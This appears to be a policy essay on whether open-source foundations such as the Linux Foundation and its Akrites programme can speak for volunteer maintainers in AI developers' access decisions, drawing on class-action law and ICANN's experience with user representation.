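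A developer then asks the foundation whether flaws should stay secret for 30 days or 90 before publication. Most maintainers work on their projects in the evenings and would prefer 90. The staff choose 30 because they sincerely believe that faster publication makes users safer, and the companies that pay them agree. Whether this is a good result depends on how one weighs volunteers' evenings against users' safety, and maintainers have no way to bring their own view into the decision. They also cannot replace the staff if a worse director takes over, or try a rival that might have cut the four hours to two.

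A defender of the results-only view could reply that maintainers would be foolish to give up six hours a week in return for a vote that few of them would cast. Developers would be perverse to ignore the foundation just because nobody elected it. Its record is a good reason to listen to it, and perhaps to prefer its advice to that of a clumsy elected committee. But the record doesn't entitle the foundation to consent on the maintainers' behalf. The developer could reasonably adopt the 30-day limit on the foundation's advice, but it would be wrong to announce that maintainers had agreed to it, or to turn away those who object.

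Scharpf's own account of output legitimacy requires good results and also protections against the abuse of power, such as individual rights, independent courts and officials who answer to voters. People need these protections most when a body that used to serve them well stops doing so.

### How courts and legislators test representatives

Courts have had to decide when one person's lawsuit can bind others who took no part in it. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). In *The Story of Hansberry* (2004), the legal scholar Jay Tidmarsh describes it as the foundation for modern class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many.

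The case concerned an agreement among some 500 landowners in Chicago that no Black person could buy, rent or occupy their land. It would take effect only if the owners of 95 percent of the street frontage signed. In an earlier lawsuit, one owner had sued four people on behalf of herself and the other owners. Both sides accepted that the 95 percent had signed, though the actual figure was about 54 percent, and the court enforced the agreement. When the Hansberrys, who were Black, acquired land in the area, other owners sued them. The Illinois courts held that the earlier suit had settled the question of signatures for everyone, including the Hansberrys.

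The Supreme Court reversed the decision. The owner in the first suit wanted to enforce the agreement, so she couldn't represent people whose interest was in defeating it. The four people she sued couldn't represent them either, because they weren't treated in that case as defending anyone but themselves. The Court accepted that a class suit can bind absent people, since some groups are too large for every member to appear, but only if the procedure fairly protects their interests. A representative therefore doesn't legally need every member's authorisation, but it can't be on the opposite side from the people it binds.

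Conflicts can be less obvious than this. *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a proposed settlement for people exposed to asbestos. Those already ill wanted generous payments soon. Others were still healthy but might fall ill years later, so they needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. The same representatives had negotiated for everyone, and the Supreme Court refused to approve a single class for the settlement. Courts can handle such conflicts by creating *subclasses*, each with its own representative. Maintainers could need something similar if a developer offered a fixed sum to split between repairs now and support for small projects later.

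A further danger arises when people cannot choose another representative. US federal law gave a railway union the exclusive right to bargain for locomotive firemen, who tended the engines' fires. The union refused to admit Black firemen and negotiated limits on the jobs they could hold. In *Steele v. Louisville and Nashville Railroad* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a union with this exclusive right must represent every worker in the group fairly, including non-members. The union could still treat workers differently for relevant reasons such as seniority. Where necessary, it also had to tell non-members what it planned and give them a chance to be heard. If a developer agreed to deal with only one intermediary, maintainers would be in a similar position. They could resign from it, but the terms it negotiated would still affect them.

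It would be impractical for millions of consumers to elect the leaders of organisations that represent them, so the European Union relies on other checks. Directive 2020/1828 sets conditions for organisations that bring lawsuits for consumers in other member states. They must be non-profit, have at least a year's record of protecting consumers, and be independent of businesses and others with an economic interest in the case. They must also publish information about their management, their activities and, in general terms, their sources of funding. National authorities must check at least every five years that each organisation still qualifies.

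In each of these systems, a judge or public authority can reject an unsuitable representative, but no outsider can do this in access decisions. A maintainer who thinks a foundation has misrepresented her to Anthropic can complain to the foundation or to Anthropic, and both may be content with the arrangement.

### Six questions for any intermediary

When no judge rules on an intermediary's standing, outsiders have to assess it themselves. Six questions cover most of what the theories and legal tests have in common. A body need not do well on all of them. An advocacy group that only publishes its opinions needs little authority from anyone, but a body whose agreement will settle the matter for thousands of people needs a great deal.

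1. **Who authorised the body, and for what?** An election or a members' vote is good evidence, but the mandate has limits. Maintainers who ask a foundation to sort their security reports have not asked it to agree on who may use the next model. If nobody authorised the body, it matters whether the represented have heard its claim and had a real chance to reject it.
2. **Can the represented remove it or leave?** The right to leave is worth much less if the developer will deal with no one else.
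3. **Who pays it?** A body that depends on a few funders has reason to keep them happy. The amount matters less than whether the body could survive after disagreeing with them.
4. **How does it learn what they want?** Membership figures don't answer this, since Olson showed that people often join for the services. A survey or open meeting is better evidence, especially if the body looked for people who don't usually take part.
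5. **Does it report back?** The represented need to know what it asked for, what it gave up and why. During an embargo the report may have to wait, but a late report still lets them decide whether to trust the body next time.
6. **What happens when they disagree?** The body might pass on a minority's view alongside the majority's, let each side choose its own representative, or decline to take a single position. If it always reports a united view from thousands of people, it has probably left some of them out.

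## Open-source foundations as the voice of volunteer maintainers

An AI developer that wants to hear from maintainers will probably ask a foundation first. Open-source foundations hold trademarks, pay for servers and employ staff who can spend weeks in meetings. The largest, the Linux Foundation, hosts Linux, Kubernetes, PyTorch and many other projects, and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

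Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, spoke up for maintainers on the day Project Glasswing launched. In *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), he wrote that the best security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and that maintainers should get the new ones for free. He also expected AI to relieve maintainers of so much security work that people would have "more incentive to become a maintainer". Most maintainers would presumably welcome free tools, but the second claim looks doubtful after a year in which the security reports they receive multiplied. The only maintainer Zemlin cited was Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who works for the foundation. Kroah-Hartman was sceptical at first but later told him that some AI-written patches were "pretty good".

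### The Linux Foundation's members and board

The foundation is legally a trade association, a non-profit that serves its members' common business interests. Its members are mostly companies, which pay fees by tier. The charter of KernelCI (2018), a testing project that the foundation hosts, listed the foundation's fees at the time as $500,000 for the top tier, $100,000 for the next, and between $5,000 and $20,000 for the lowest, depending on the member's number of employees. Each top-tier company appoints a director, while those in the lower tiers elect a few between them.

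Individuals could once pay to join the Linux Foundation, and its bylaws entitled them to choose two or more directors. In 2016 the foundation removed that clause and turned individual members into "supporters" without a vote, as Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* reported. The foundation did not announce the change, which the magazine pointed out gave more power to the companies that provide most of the money. The foundation's website (2026) still distinguishes corporate members from individual supporters.

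Two directors could never have outvoted the companies, but they could read the board's papers, ask it to explain its actions and tell other developers what they thought of the answers. If they kept quiet, individual members could vote for someone else.

Linux kernel developers still have an indirect say in who sits on the Linux Foundation's board. They elect a Technical Advisory Board, whose chair has traditionally been one of the foundation's directors. This helps only one large and unusually well-organised project. The maintainer of a small JavaScript package has no vote in that election, even if millions of programs use the package.

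The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, also lets people involved in its work elect one individual representative to its governing board and some members of the council that oversees its technical projects. Member companies hold most of the other seats on the governing board. The voters have chosen to spend time on OpenSSF, so they are probably more interested in security than the average maintainer and better able to attend meetings.

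The foundation has done a good deal for developers without asking them to vote on it. It pays for the servers that distribute the kernel, runs a mentorship programme and helps developers travel to conferences they couldn't otherwise afford, according to the Linux news site LWN, which disclosed that the foundation also sponsors LWN's travel. The foundation's legal work helped make the European Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital product security, friendlier to free software. Volunteers would have struggled to follow that law through the European institutions. Many of the foundation's corporate members sell products built on open-source code, so they had their own reasons to want a law that didn't discourage developers from writing it.

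### Foundations that developers control

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts projects such as the Apache web server, gives votes to individuals. The foundation's *Members* explains that existing members nominate and elect new ones for their contributions, usually after a year or more of work on Apache projects. Each member has one vote in board elections, held at least every 13 months. Members vote by email over about two days, so volunteers don't need to travel or take time off work. A company can't buy a vote, but it can employ members.

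Apache members can't speak officially for the foundation, and they can't direct a project unless they have a role in it. An AI developer who asks an Apache member for advice may get an excellent answer, but it is only that member's opinion. This limit helps guard against the kind of informal representation that Salkin describes.

Members can also read the archives of all Apache mailing lists, including private ones about security and fundraising. If the foundation's officers negotiated something in confidence, hundreds of members who took no part in the talks could later check what the officers had agreed to.

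Apache's members still don't represent maintainers as a whole. Existing members choose new ones, and asking to join is frowned upon, so membership favours people who have contributed for years and whom other members have noticed. Membership also covers only Apache's own projects, so even a unanimous vote would not show what the maintainers of curl or OpenSSL want.

Debian, a project that assembles a free operating system, comes closer to a democracy. Its thousand or so developers elect a leader every year and can remove the leader or overturn a decision by a general vote. In late 2023 they voted to approve a public statement on the Cyber Resilience Act. So volunteers in many countries can authorise a common position on a complicated law. But the discussion and vote took over a month, and an AI developer deciding who gets access to a new model may want an answer within days.

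The Eclipse Foundation, best known for its programming tools, combines the two approaches. Its largest corporate members appoint some directors, and the people entitled to change its projects' code elect others. The Linux Foundation gave up a similar arrangement in 2016. Eclipse's example suggests that companies will keep paying for a foundation even if they have to share the board with developers.

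### How Akrites handles a report

The Linux Foundation took on a more direct role in maintainers' work on 25 June 2026, when it launched Akrites, a programme that collects reports of flaws in widely used open-source software and coordinates the repairs. Its announcement lists 19 founding participants, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one (Linux Foundation, 2026). Eighteen are companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and six of the ten companies that received Mythos Preview at Glasswing's launch. The other is the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language and has some directors chosen by the language's developers.

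Members choose the Associate, General or Premier tier, which determines their fee. Each must also lend the project between one and ten engineers, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). If every founding participant did so, Akrites would have between 19 and 190 engineers. Even 19 would be a large team for open-source security, where many projects depend on one person's spare time.

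When Akrites receives a report of a flaw, it merges the report with any duplicates, checks that the flaw is real, prepares a repair, and then coordinates the disclosure so that the people who need the fix can get it at the same time. It is building its platform on VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 for managing such reports. Akrites is adding language models that spot duplicates and write patches, so a maintainer may receive an AI-written patch for a flaw that another AI found.

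It is less clear when the maintainer first hears about the flaw. Francis Perron (2026), who directs Akrites' response team, wrote on a public mailing list that the team would by default have a patch ready "before any disclosure", and that it would try its best to involve maintainers early in developing the fix. Both can be true if the team contacts the maintainer privately while it works on the patch. But a commitment to try is weaker than a promise, and a maintainer who learns of the flaw only after the patch is finished has lost the chance to propose a simpler repair.

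Some companies may get protection before the maintainer knows of the flaw. Athena, a rival coalition led by the security firm Chainguard, reports a flaw to Akrites only after building a fix and protecting its own members, according to *Chainguard Adds New Members to Athena Coalition*, a company release published by AAP.

By mid-August Akrites had received thousands of reports, and it planned to begin accepting automated ones in September. There is little public evidence of what it has achieved since. The highlights of the Linux Foundation's November newsletter cover AI agents, new certifications and four research reports, but not Akrites. This is weak evidence of a problem, because a confidential programme may be repairing flaws that it can't yet discuss. But Akrites could, without helping attackers, publish how many reports it has closed and how many of its patches maintainers have accepted.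 Maintainers would need those numbers to judge whether it is useful to them.

### What a single partner could do for maintainers

If twenty companies scan the same library with similar models, its maintainer may receive twenty reports of one flaw, each with a different patch. At present, the maintainer usually has to work out that they describe the same problem. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the open letter from Akrites' founding participants, promises "a single, predictable partner" instead. It adds that every extra party that knows about an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely, so central handling could be safer as well as less work.

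Removing duplicates alone would not be enough. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, estimated that 30 percent of the reports Akrites had received were duplicates. If the same share of the 70 or so messages that OpenSSL now gets each month were duplicates, about 49 would remain, over five times as many as before. Most of the benefit would have to come from the later steps, in which Akrites' engineers reject false reports and write working fixes.

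Companies are also well placed to supply this help, since some have found more flaws than they can handle. Poireault reported that banks had told Chainguard they had used frontier AI models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Without something like Akrites, such a bank can leave the flaw alone or send it to the maintainer and hope it gets fixed. Endor Labs, a security firm that helped found Akrites, said that under 5 percent of recently validated open-source flaws had a patch. The firm sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but Anthropic also described repair as the bottleneck.

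The Linux Foundation promises to return fixes to the original projects "on maintainers' terms". This matters to users as well as maintainers, because a company could instead keep a repaired copy for its own customers, which would leave everyone else exposed and create a second version of the code to maintain. If the fix goes back to the original project, all its users get the same protection.

A list of corporate members can also mislead readers about who does the work. Companies such as Google, Intel and Red Hat employ many of the people who maintain parts of the Linux kernel. An engineer whom Red Hat lends to Akrites may know how annoying a vague report is, and may maintain another project at weekends. Such an engineer is part of the open-source community. But their employer decides whether they stay at Akrites and can tell them to prioritise the code in its own products.

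The Rust Foundation's backing of Akrites is better evidence of what developers think than another bank's would be. Its chief executive, Rebecca Rumbul, said that companies and others had long taken maintainers' goodwill for granted in security work, and she welcomed Akrites' promise of money and full-time support. She said this before Akrites had handled any reports through its finished platform.

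### The dispute over "maintainer of last resort"

Most of the trouble came from a statement in the launch announcement that Akrites would act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages with no active maintainer, so that fixes would still reach their users.

On 31 July Eli Schwartz, a developer with the Linux distribution Gentoo, attacked the idea on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. The thread, *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, had begun with news that the security coordinator of GNOME, a Linux desktop, was looking for a successor after six years. Schwartz had heard that Akrites would take over projects that did not repair their software "fast enough". Schwartz argued that the Linux Foundation was offering to fix volunteers' projects without them, when it should have been giving them the financial support they had lacked for 20 years. Yves-Alexis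 Perez (2026), of Debian, asked in reply where Akrites had written this.

Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) made a narrower complaint. Companies may legitimately keep repaired versions of other people's software, as Linux distributions already do, but Bachmeyer thought it "incredibly hostile" for Akrites to appoint itself general maintainer of last resort. Bachmeyer also brought up xz-utils, a set of compression tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan became its co-maintainer after a campaign of complaints that the project was poorly maintained, then hid a back door in it that a developer discovered in 2024. Since then, open-source developers have been wary of anyone who declares a project neglected and offers to take it over.

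David Wheeler (2026) replied that Schwartz had misunderstood. He quoted the announcement and stressed that the last resort applied only where there was no active maintainer, not where a maintainer was slow. Wheeler works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, and he said he did not speak for the programme. He was right about the text, because a maintainer who takes two months over a repair is clearly still active.

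However, someone has to decide who counts as active. Sebastian Pipping (2026) asked for an official answer on how many weeks a maintainer could go without a fix, or without any changes to the code, before Akrites considered them inactive. Kroah-Hartman suggested that a blog post from Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation fund that provides Akrites' first money, might explain the method. Perron joined the thread the same day, but he wrote about how Akrites handles reports and did not answer the question.

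*weekend at bernies* (2026), a May post with nearly the same title as Alpha-Omega's, examined the 5,874 code repositories behind the most heavily used packages in 16 package managers, the services programmers use to download ready-made code. It sorted the repositories by what had happened in them over the previous year.

| Category | What happened in the past year | Share | Repositories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
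| Active | People regularly changed the code, or there was a new release | 48.8% | About 2,870 |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with write access handled an issue or a change | 20.2% | About 1,190 |
| Dead | The owner had archived it, or nobody with write access responded to issues and proposed changes | 12.1% | 713 |
| Unknown | No activity, but nobody had asked for any either | 18.9% | About 1,110 |

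Akrites could take responsibility for about 700 of these projects if it stepped in only where a repository was dead, or about 3,000 if it stepped in wherever a repository was not active. Many of the 3,000 have someone who would accept a good patch. The developer of a small package may have finished it and had no reason to change it since 2019.

Even the strict definition can misclassify authors. *weekend at bernies* requires evidence that nobody responded, to avoid listing authors who have taken a year off. But an author who ignores every message during that year would still meet its definition of dead, as would one who reads security reports, decides they are all worthless and leaves them open.

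Emily Shepherd (2026) thought it didn't matter whether a project's author was still working on it. An author keeps the copyright after they stop work, and the licence sets out what others may do. Many licences allow anyone to publish a modified copy, known as a *fork*, but some don't allow the fork to use the project's name. On this view, Akrites can't become the maintainer of someone else's project by declaring itself the maintainer.

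Aaron Rainbolt (2026) called this splitting hairs and pointed to cJSON, a small library that many C programs use to read data. Rainbolt described it as unmaintained, with many flaws that AI had found and nobody to fix them, so every program using it would stay vulnerable. If the licence required a new name, Akrites could choose one, as the Linux Foundation did with Valkey, its fork of the database Redis. An author who disliked Akrites' use of the old name could ask it to stop.

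Rainbolt seems right about users. An absent maintainer's claim to be left alone is weak when respecting it would leave a known flaw in thousands of programs. *weekend at bernies* found 110 published warnings about flaws in the packages it studied that had no repaired version. But a new name also causes more problems than Rainbolt suggests. Each developer whose program uses cJSON would have to hear about the fork and change their own code, and the users most at risk are probably those whose software nobody is monitoring.

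Keeping a package's old name would reach many more people, but it often requires control of the account that publishes it. Among the dead and dormant packages in the May study, 1,414 had exactly one account that could publish a new version. If that account's owner has disappeared, only the registry, the service that distributes the package, can give the name to someone else. Two of Akrites' founders, GitHub and Sonatype, control the main registries for JavaScript (npm) and Java (Maven Central). They could make takeovers quick, which would help in cases like cJSON but also gives developers good reason to want the definition of "active" settled before anyone uses it.

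Akrites could meet most of the objections with little effort. It could publish its definition, write privately to every known maintainer before stepping in, treat any reply as proof that the maintainer is active, and return the project to its author on request. A short wait for replies would leave some users exposed for longer, so if a flaw is urgent, Akrites might be justified in publishing a single fix first and discussing who controls the project afterwards.

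### Whether Akrites may speak for maintainers

Akrites has a weak claim to maintainers' authorisation. Its launch announcement describes commitments by companies and the Rust Foundation but mentions no vote or survey of maintainers. When maintainers accept a patch, they do authorise that piece of work, but their consent doesn't extend to decisions about access.

Maintainers also have no obvious way to replace the people in charge. The announcement invites organisations that contribute engineers or money to join, and describes no seats for anyone else. Voting may work as it does at LF Edge (2021), another Linux Foundation project, which funds a branch of cloud computing and has the same three membership tiers. There, each Premier member appoints a voting member of the governing board, and General members elect others. An association can join as an Associate, but this gives its own members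 no rights. If Akrites follows the same pattern, Ericsson, a Premier member, has a vote, while an association of 5,000 maintainers could join without any of them getting one. Individuals might still be able to contribute code without becoming members, as the charter of the Hyperledger Foundation, another of the foundation's projects, allows.

Leaving is easier, at least for now, because a project can decline Akrites' patches and still receive reports of flaws directly from other people. But Akrites' main selling point is that companies will stop reporting separately. The more companies do so, the more reports a maintainer will miss by refusing to deal with Akrites, and the closer Akrites will come to the position of the railway union in *Steele*. Akrites would then owe fair treatment to projects that dislike it, including those that refuse AI-written reports.

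Akrites is funded by members' fees and by Alpha-Omega, to which Anthropic is a donor. With 19 founding participants, it could probably survive a dispute with any one of them, but it would find it much harder to oppose something they all wanted, such as a strict deadline for repairs. Demi Marie Obenour, another participant in the oss-security thread, thought that companies wanted this kind of guarantee, and pointed out that maintainers might not agree to give one even for a lot of money. A foundation can take the maintainers' side when only a few of its many funders object, but when all the funders want the same thing, it needs another source of income or a board they don't control to do so.

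Akrites will learn a lot about how maintainers like to receive reports by seeing which patches they accept, rewrite or ignore. But someone would have to ask maintainers whether they want a model released sooner, or to fewer companies, because their responses to patches won't show this. Akrites staff answer questions in public, as Perron did, and the organisation plans to let anyone use its finished platform. It would earn more trust by publishing regular figures, including how often it acts as maintainer of last resort.

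Disagreement among maintainers is a smaller problem as long as Akrites sticks to repairs. Each project can accept or reject a patch, so Akrites never needs to find out what maintainers as a whole believe. But a single statement to an AI developer would have to represent people who want early access, people who want fewer reports and people who want nothing to do with AI.

Akrites has enough authority to coordinate repairs, but it needs clearer rules before it takes over abandoned projects, and it has no mandate to consent to access decisions on maintainers' behalf. The Linux Foundation as a whole is in much the same position outside the kernel. AI developers should still listen to both, since few organisations know more about the work a new model creates. But Anthropic and OpenAI are members of Akrites, so either would be relying on a body it helps to pay for if it cited Akrites' approval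 as proof that maintainers agreed.

The Linux Foundation could obtain a limited mandate from maintainers without setting up an elected assembly. The data in *weekend at bernies* imply that about 4,000 of the most important repositories are active or dormant, so each has at least one person who has recently responded to something. The foundation could send these people one question about a coming access decision, give each repository one vote, and publish the result with the number who didn't reply. Small projects outside the list would have no vote, and a short question can't capture every view. But answering would take only a few minutes, and Olson thought people would make small efforts like this for a cause.

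## Elected and reserved seats for internet users at ICANN

In 2000 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. It held only one such election, and has since given users an advisory committee, one seat on the board and a share in some joint powers. If the Linux Foundation polled maintainers, it would be trying something similar on a smaller scale.

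ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit founded in 1998. It sets the rules for domain names, such as wikipedia.org, and coordinates the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. Companies, engineers, campaigners, academics and governments take part in its decisions, which makes it a multistakeholder body.

Many of ICANN's decisions look technical but also settle policy questions. When ICANN creates a new ending for web addresses, it must decide how far trademark owners can stop other people from using a name. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), written by ten research teams from around the world, argued that such choices could affect every internet user, even those without a domain name. But each user's stake is small, and most users have never heard of ICANN.

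### The election of 2000

ICANN's founders set aside nine of its 19 board seats for "at large" directors but didn't settle how to choose them. In 2000 ICANN held elections for five of these seats, one for each region of the world.

Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register online. ICANN then mailed each applicant a letter with a PIN, which they needed to activate their membership. The letter made it harder for one person to register many times. A committee nominated some candidates, and others got onto the ballot by collecting support from members. Up to seven candidates stood in each region, and members ranked them online in the first ten days of October.

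*ICANN Swamped With At-Large Registrations* (Afzali, 2000) reported that ICANN had expected 10,000 registrations. ICANN received over 158,000, and over 76,000 of these applicants activated their membership in time, according to its *At Large Membership and Elections* (2000). ICANN (2000) announced that just over 34,000 then voted. Turnout was about 45 percent of active members but only 22 percent of applicants. Some people never received their PIN, and others had trouble voting. An unknown number never managed to apply because the registration servers could not handle the demand.

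The response shows that many people will spend a few minutes on an obscure institution if it gives them a vote, as Olson's account of small efforts would suggest. But only about one in ten thousand of the world's internet users voted.

In most countries hardly anyone explained the election to the public. Japan and Germany were exceptions, with intensive campaigns to register voters, and the NGO and Academic ICANN Study raised the concern that one well-organised country could capture a whole region's seat. The results were at least consistent with that concern. HPCwire (2000) reported that Asia-Pacific elected Masanobu Katoh, who worked for Fujitsu in Japan, and Europe elected Andy Mueller-Maguhn, a self-employed journalist and consultant in Germany. Latin America and Africa chose people from technology companies in Brazil and Ghana. Each region had only one seat, so no country could have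 won more than one of the five.

Candidates also complained that ICANN, citing privacy, would not tell them who the voters were. The refusal protected voters from unwanted messages but favoured candidates who were already well known or had an organisation behind them.

### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

The research teams found that people in every region generally regarded the election as legitimate despite its faults. They recommended keeping registration open to everyone and letting users elect at least as many directors as the nine chosen by ICANN's industry and technical organisations. They also reported that members wanted to discuss ICANN's decisions, but ICANN had given them nowhere to do so.

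ICANN's own study committee reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In October 2001 it proposed that only domain name owners should vote, as Wagner (2001) reported in *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?*. Owners are easier to identify because they have already registered a name, but the rule would have excluded most of the people the election was meant to include.

*ICANN At Large Membership At a Crossroads* traces the dispute to disagreement about ICANN's purpose. If ICANN is a technical body, its directors mainly need expertise and a popular vote may choose the wrong people, but if it makes public policy, the people affected should help choose the directors. ICANN tried to satisfy both sides in 2000, which made its rules inconsistent.

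In early 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that a self-selected pool of unknown voters could not give ICANN a workable board. The board dropped direct elections that year. Fraud and capture were real risks, but ICANN could have reduced several of the problems of the 2000 election with stronger servers, more time and better publicity. The unresolved dispute over its purpose probably better explains why ICANN never tried again. *Public Participation in ICANN*, a Harvard study, called the 2000 vote a relative success at a tactical level, but judged the wider experiment in at-large representation a failure.

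### How a user's concern reaches the board

Under At-Large, the system that replaced elections, local groups such as computer clubs and consumer associations belong to one of five regional organisations. Each regional organisation picks two members of the At-Large Advisory Committee, and ICANN's nominating committee picks another five. At-Large chooses one voting director on ICANN's board, while the organisations responsible for generic names such as .com, country names such as .uk, and numerical addresses choose two each.

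A shopkeeper who owns a domain name might want to tell ICANN's board that she objects to a possible rule requiring her phone number to appear in a public directory. *Review of the ICANN At-Large Community* (Mackenzie, Thorne and colleagues, 2017), the draft of an independent review that ICANN's bylaws required, gives the most detailed account of what could happen next. Mackenzie, Thorne and colleagues counted 211 local groups, many of them inactive.

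The shopkeeper would first need to join a group. If none suited her, she could start one, but accreditation took nine steps, including checks by ICANN's staff, a review by the regional organisation and often a vote by the Advisory Committee. In 2017 three of the five regional organisations also let individuals join directly, and the other two were preparing to. One person who had joined this way told a meeting that he did not know what he could do as a member.

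Her group might then raise the matter with the committee, where a volunteer would judge whether it affected users enough to deserve a response. If so, the committee had 40 days to consult people around the world, write a comment and approve it. It answered 35 of ICANN's 62 public consultations in 2012 but only 16 of 46 in 2016, according to the At-Large Advisory Committee's *At-Large Review Recommendations Feasibility Assessment & Implementation Plan* (2017). The committee said it had chosen to concentrate on issues that mattered to users. This is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but the shopkeeper would have no remedy if her issue were among the 30 it skipped.

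Even a good comment could come too late, because working groups may have spent months on a proposal before it reaches public consultation. The organisation for generic names runs the groups that write most of the rules that would affect her, and they work mainly in English. She could join one, and one participant told the reviewers that an unaffiliated person could do this more easily than take part in At-Large. But she would need to follow long technical discussions among people whose employers pay them to attend.

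The board makes the final decision and may reject the committee's advice. The director chosen by At-Large can vote, but every ICANN director must act in ICANN's best interests and not as the representative of whoever selected them. The director then in office reminded the reviewers of this several times. Users therefore do not have a delegate on the board, though a sympathetic director can still make sure that the board considers an objection before it votes.

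### The 2017 review

The reviewers interviewed more than 100 people and received 242 survey responses. Most respondents supported At-Large's mission. But about half of those from At-Large, and about three-quarters of those from ICANN's board and other bodies, did not think its groups truly represented users' opinions. When asked to describe At-Large, 58 percent of the outsiders and 30 percent of its own members chose the statement that its members mainly act in their own interests. Still, about 80 percent of each group thought that ICANN took At-Large's advice into account at least to some extent.

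The reviewers heard many complaints that the same few people rotated between leadership posts and spent their time on internal procedure. They noted that a third of the local groups were chapters of one organisation, the Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes internet access and supports technical standards. Two prominent members of At-Large said that ICANN had designed At-Large to fail by making it so complicated that volunteers would be busy managing themselves. The reviewers found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose.

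They proposed that any user should be able to join directly and, after taking an active part, vote for leaders. Term limits would be strict, and At-Large would abolish its internal working groups so that volunteers could join the groups that write policy instead. The nominating committee would list qualified candidates for director and pick one at random. A lottery would stop factions from fighting over the seat, but no user would have chosen the person who filled it.

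The Advisory Committee rejected eight of the final version's 16 recommendations, including the new membership model. It argued that the lottery would take away At-Large's power to choose its own director. It also saw no evidence that a vote would attract people to such complex and time-consuming work, or that a larger number of individuals would represent billions of users better than local groups did.

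Some of these objections are strong. Useful policy work takes months, far longer than voting, and the people who registered in 2000 might not have stayed for it. But voting also lets people replace leaders who ignore them, which matters even if few voters do policy work.

In June 2018 the board accepted the committee's alternative plan and only "received" the independent report. ICANN's *Organizational Review of the At-Large* (2018) concedes that the chosen path "veers significantly" from what the reviewers recommended. Two other parts of ICANN, one for companies that sell and manage domain names and one for non-commercial groups, complained that the plan did not answer the main criticisms and asked the board to let the whole community discuss it. The board declined, saying another round of comments would delay the improvements. Unlike the companies, the non-commercial groups have their own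 reason to criticise At-Large, because they compete with it for some volunteers.

At-Large, the body under review, largely wrote its own remedy. By the time of the board's decision, ICANN had already changed the procedure for future reviews, so that the reviewer and the body under review must broadly agree on what is wrong before anyone recommends changes. This should prevent another deadlock, but it also gives the body under review more influence over which problems are identified. ICANN's *Acceptance of At-Large2 Review Final Implementation Report* (2020) records that two items were unfinished when the board closed the At-Large review in September 2020, the rules for engaging members and a consistent way of measuring performance. Without those measurements, a user outside At-Large would struggle to tell whether it had become more representative.

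### Users' formal powers since 2016

Until 2016 the US government oversaw some of ICANN's central functions under a contract. Once it gave up this role, someone else had to be able to restrain the board, so new bylaws gave that power to five bodies, known together as the Empowered Community. They are the At-Large Advisory Committee, the committee of governments, and the three organisations responsible for generic names, country names and numerical addresses.

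Together, these bodies can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and dismiss its directors. Removing the whole board requires the support of at least four of the bodies, with no more than one against. The Advisory Committee can also start the process of removing the director At-Large selected.

Users' representatives therefore have more formal power than in the first years after the elections ended, when they could only advise. But the committee can't reject a budget alone, and users don't vote directly on how it uses its share of this power. The powers are best suited to stopping or punishing the board. They do not include a vote on ICANN's contracts with the companies and non-profits that run domain names, which is where the next big dispute arose.

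### The sale of .org

More than 10 million web addresses end in .org, and charities, clubs and campaigns hold many of them. The Public Interest Registry, a non-profit owned by the Internet Society, runs the master list of these names and charges for each one. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. ICANN had recently removed the limits on what the registry could charge, so holders of .org addresses had reason to fear higher prices.

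Under the registry's contract, ICANN could withhold its consent to the sale on reasonable grounds. ICANN (2020) asked the registry for more information three times between December and April. It published its questions and the answers that the registry allowed it to publish, and the board could read the rest.

Associations and non-profits objected to the sale, according to Associations Now's *ICANN Rejects Sale of .Org Domain to Private Equity Firm* (2020). Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry's board who led the American privacy group EPIC, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process", as EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) reported. Objectors could write to ICANN or speak at a public forum during one of its meetings, but they had no vote.

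About a third of the local groups in At-Large, the official channel for users, had been chapters of the Internet Society, which was selling the registry. Chapters run their own affairs and need not have supported the sale, but a charity that feared higher prices could reasonably have wondered whether At-Large was the right body to argue its case. In *Hansberry*, the court refused to let people be bound by a representative on the other side of a dispute. ICANN has no comparable test for its user groups.

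California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more leverage because his office regulates non-profits registered in the state, including ICANN. In January 2020 the office sent ICANN 35 questions, some about the earlier decision to remove the price limits, according to The NonProfit Times' *California AG Questioning The Sale of .ORG*. ICANN then proposed moving its deadline for a decision from February to April.

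On 15 April, California's attorney general, Becerra, opened a letter by urging ICANN's board to refuse the sale of .org, which it was due to discuss the next day (Murphy, 2020, *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate, California AG says billion-dollar deal*). In a passage reproduced by Gizmodo, Becerra pointed out that ICANN had originally chosen the registry partly because it promised to respond to the needs and views of non-commercial users. He argued that a private equity firm would exist to profit from those same users. Gizmodo also cited a report by The Register that the letter had unnerved ICANN enough to postpone its decision to 4 May.

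The board refused consent on 30 April. ICANN (2020) said the sale would create unacceptable uncertainty over the future of .org, and noted the registry's proposed change from a body serving the public interest. It said it had considered the public forum and the attorney general's letter, among other things.

The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but nobody can tell whether the board would have approved the sale without it. Non-profits had been objecting for months, and their arguments overlapped with Becerra's. Domain Name Wire (2020) speculated that ICANN might have weighed fighting Ethos in court against fighting Becerra. If so, the objectors were lucky that a public official with power over ICANN agreed with them.

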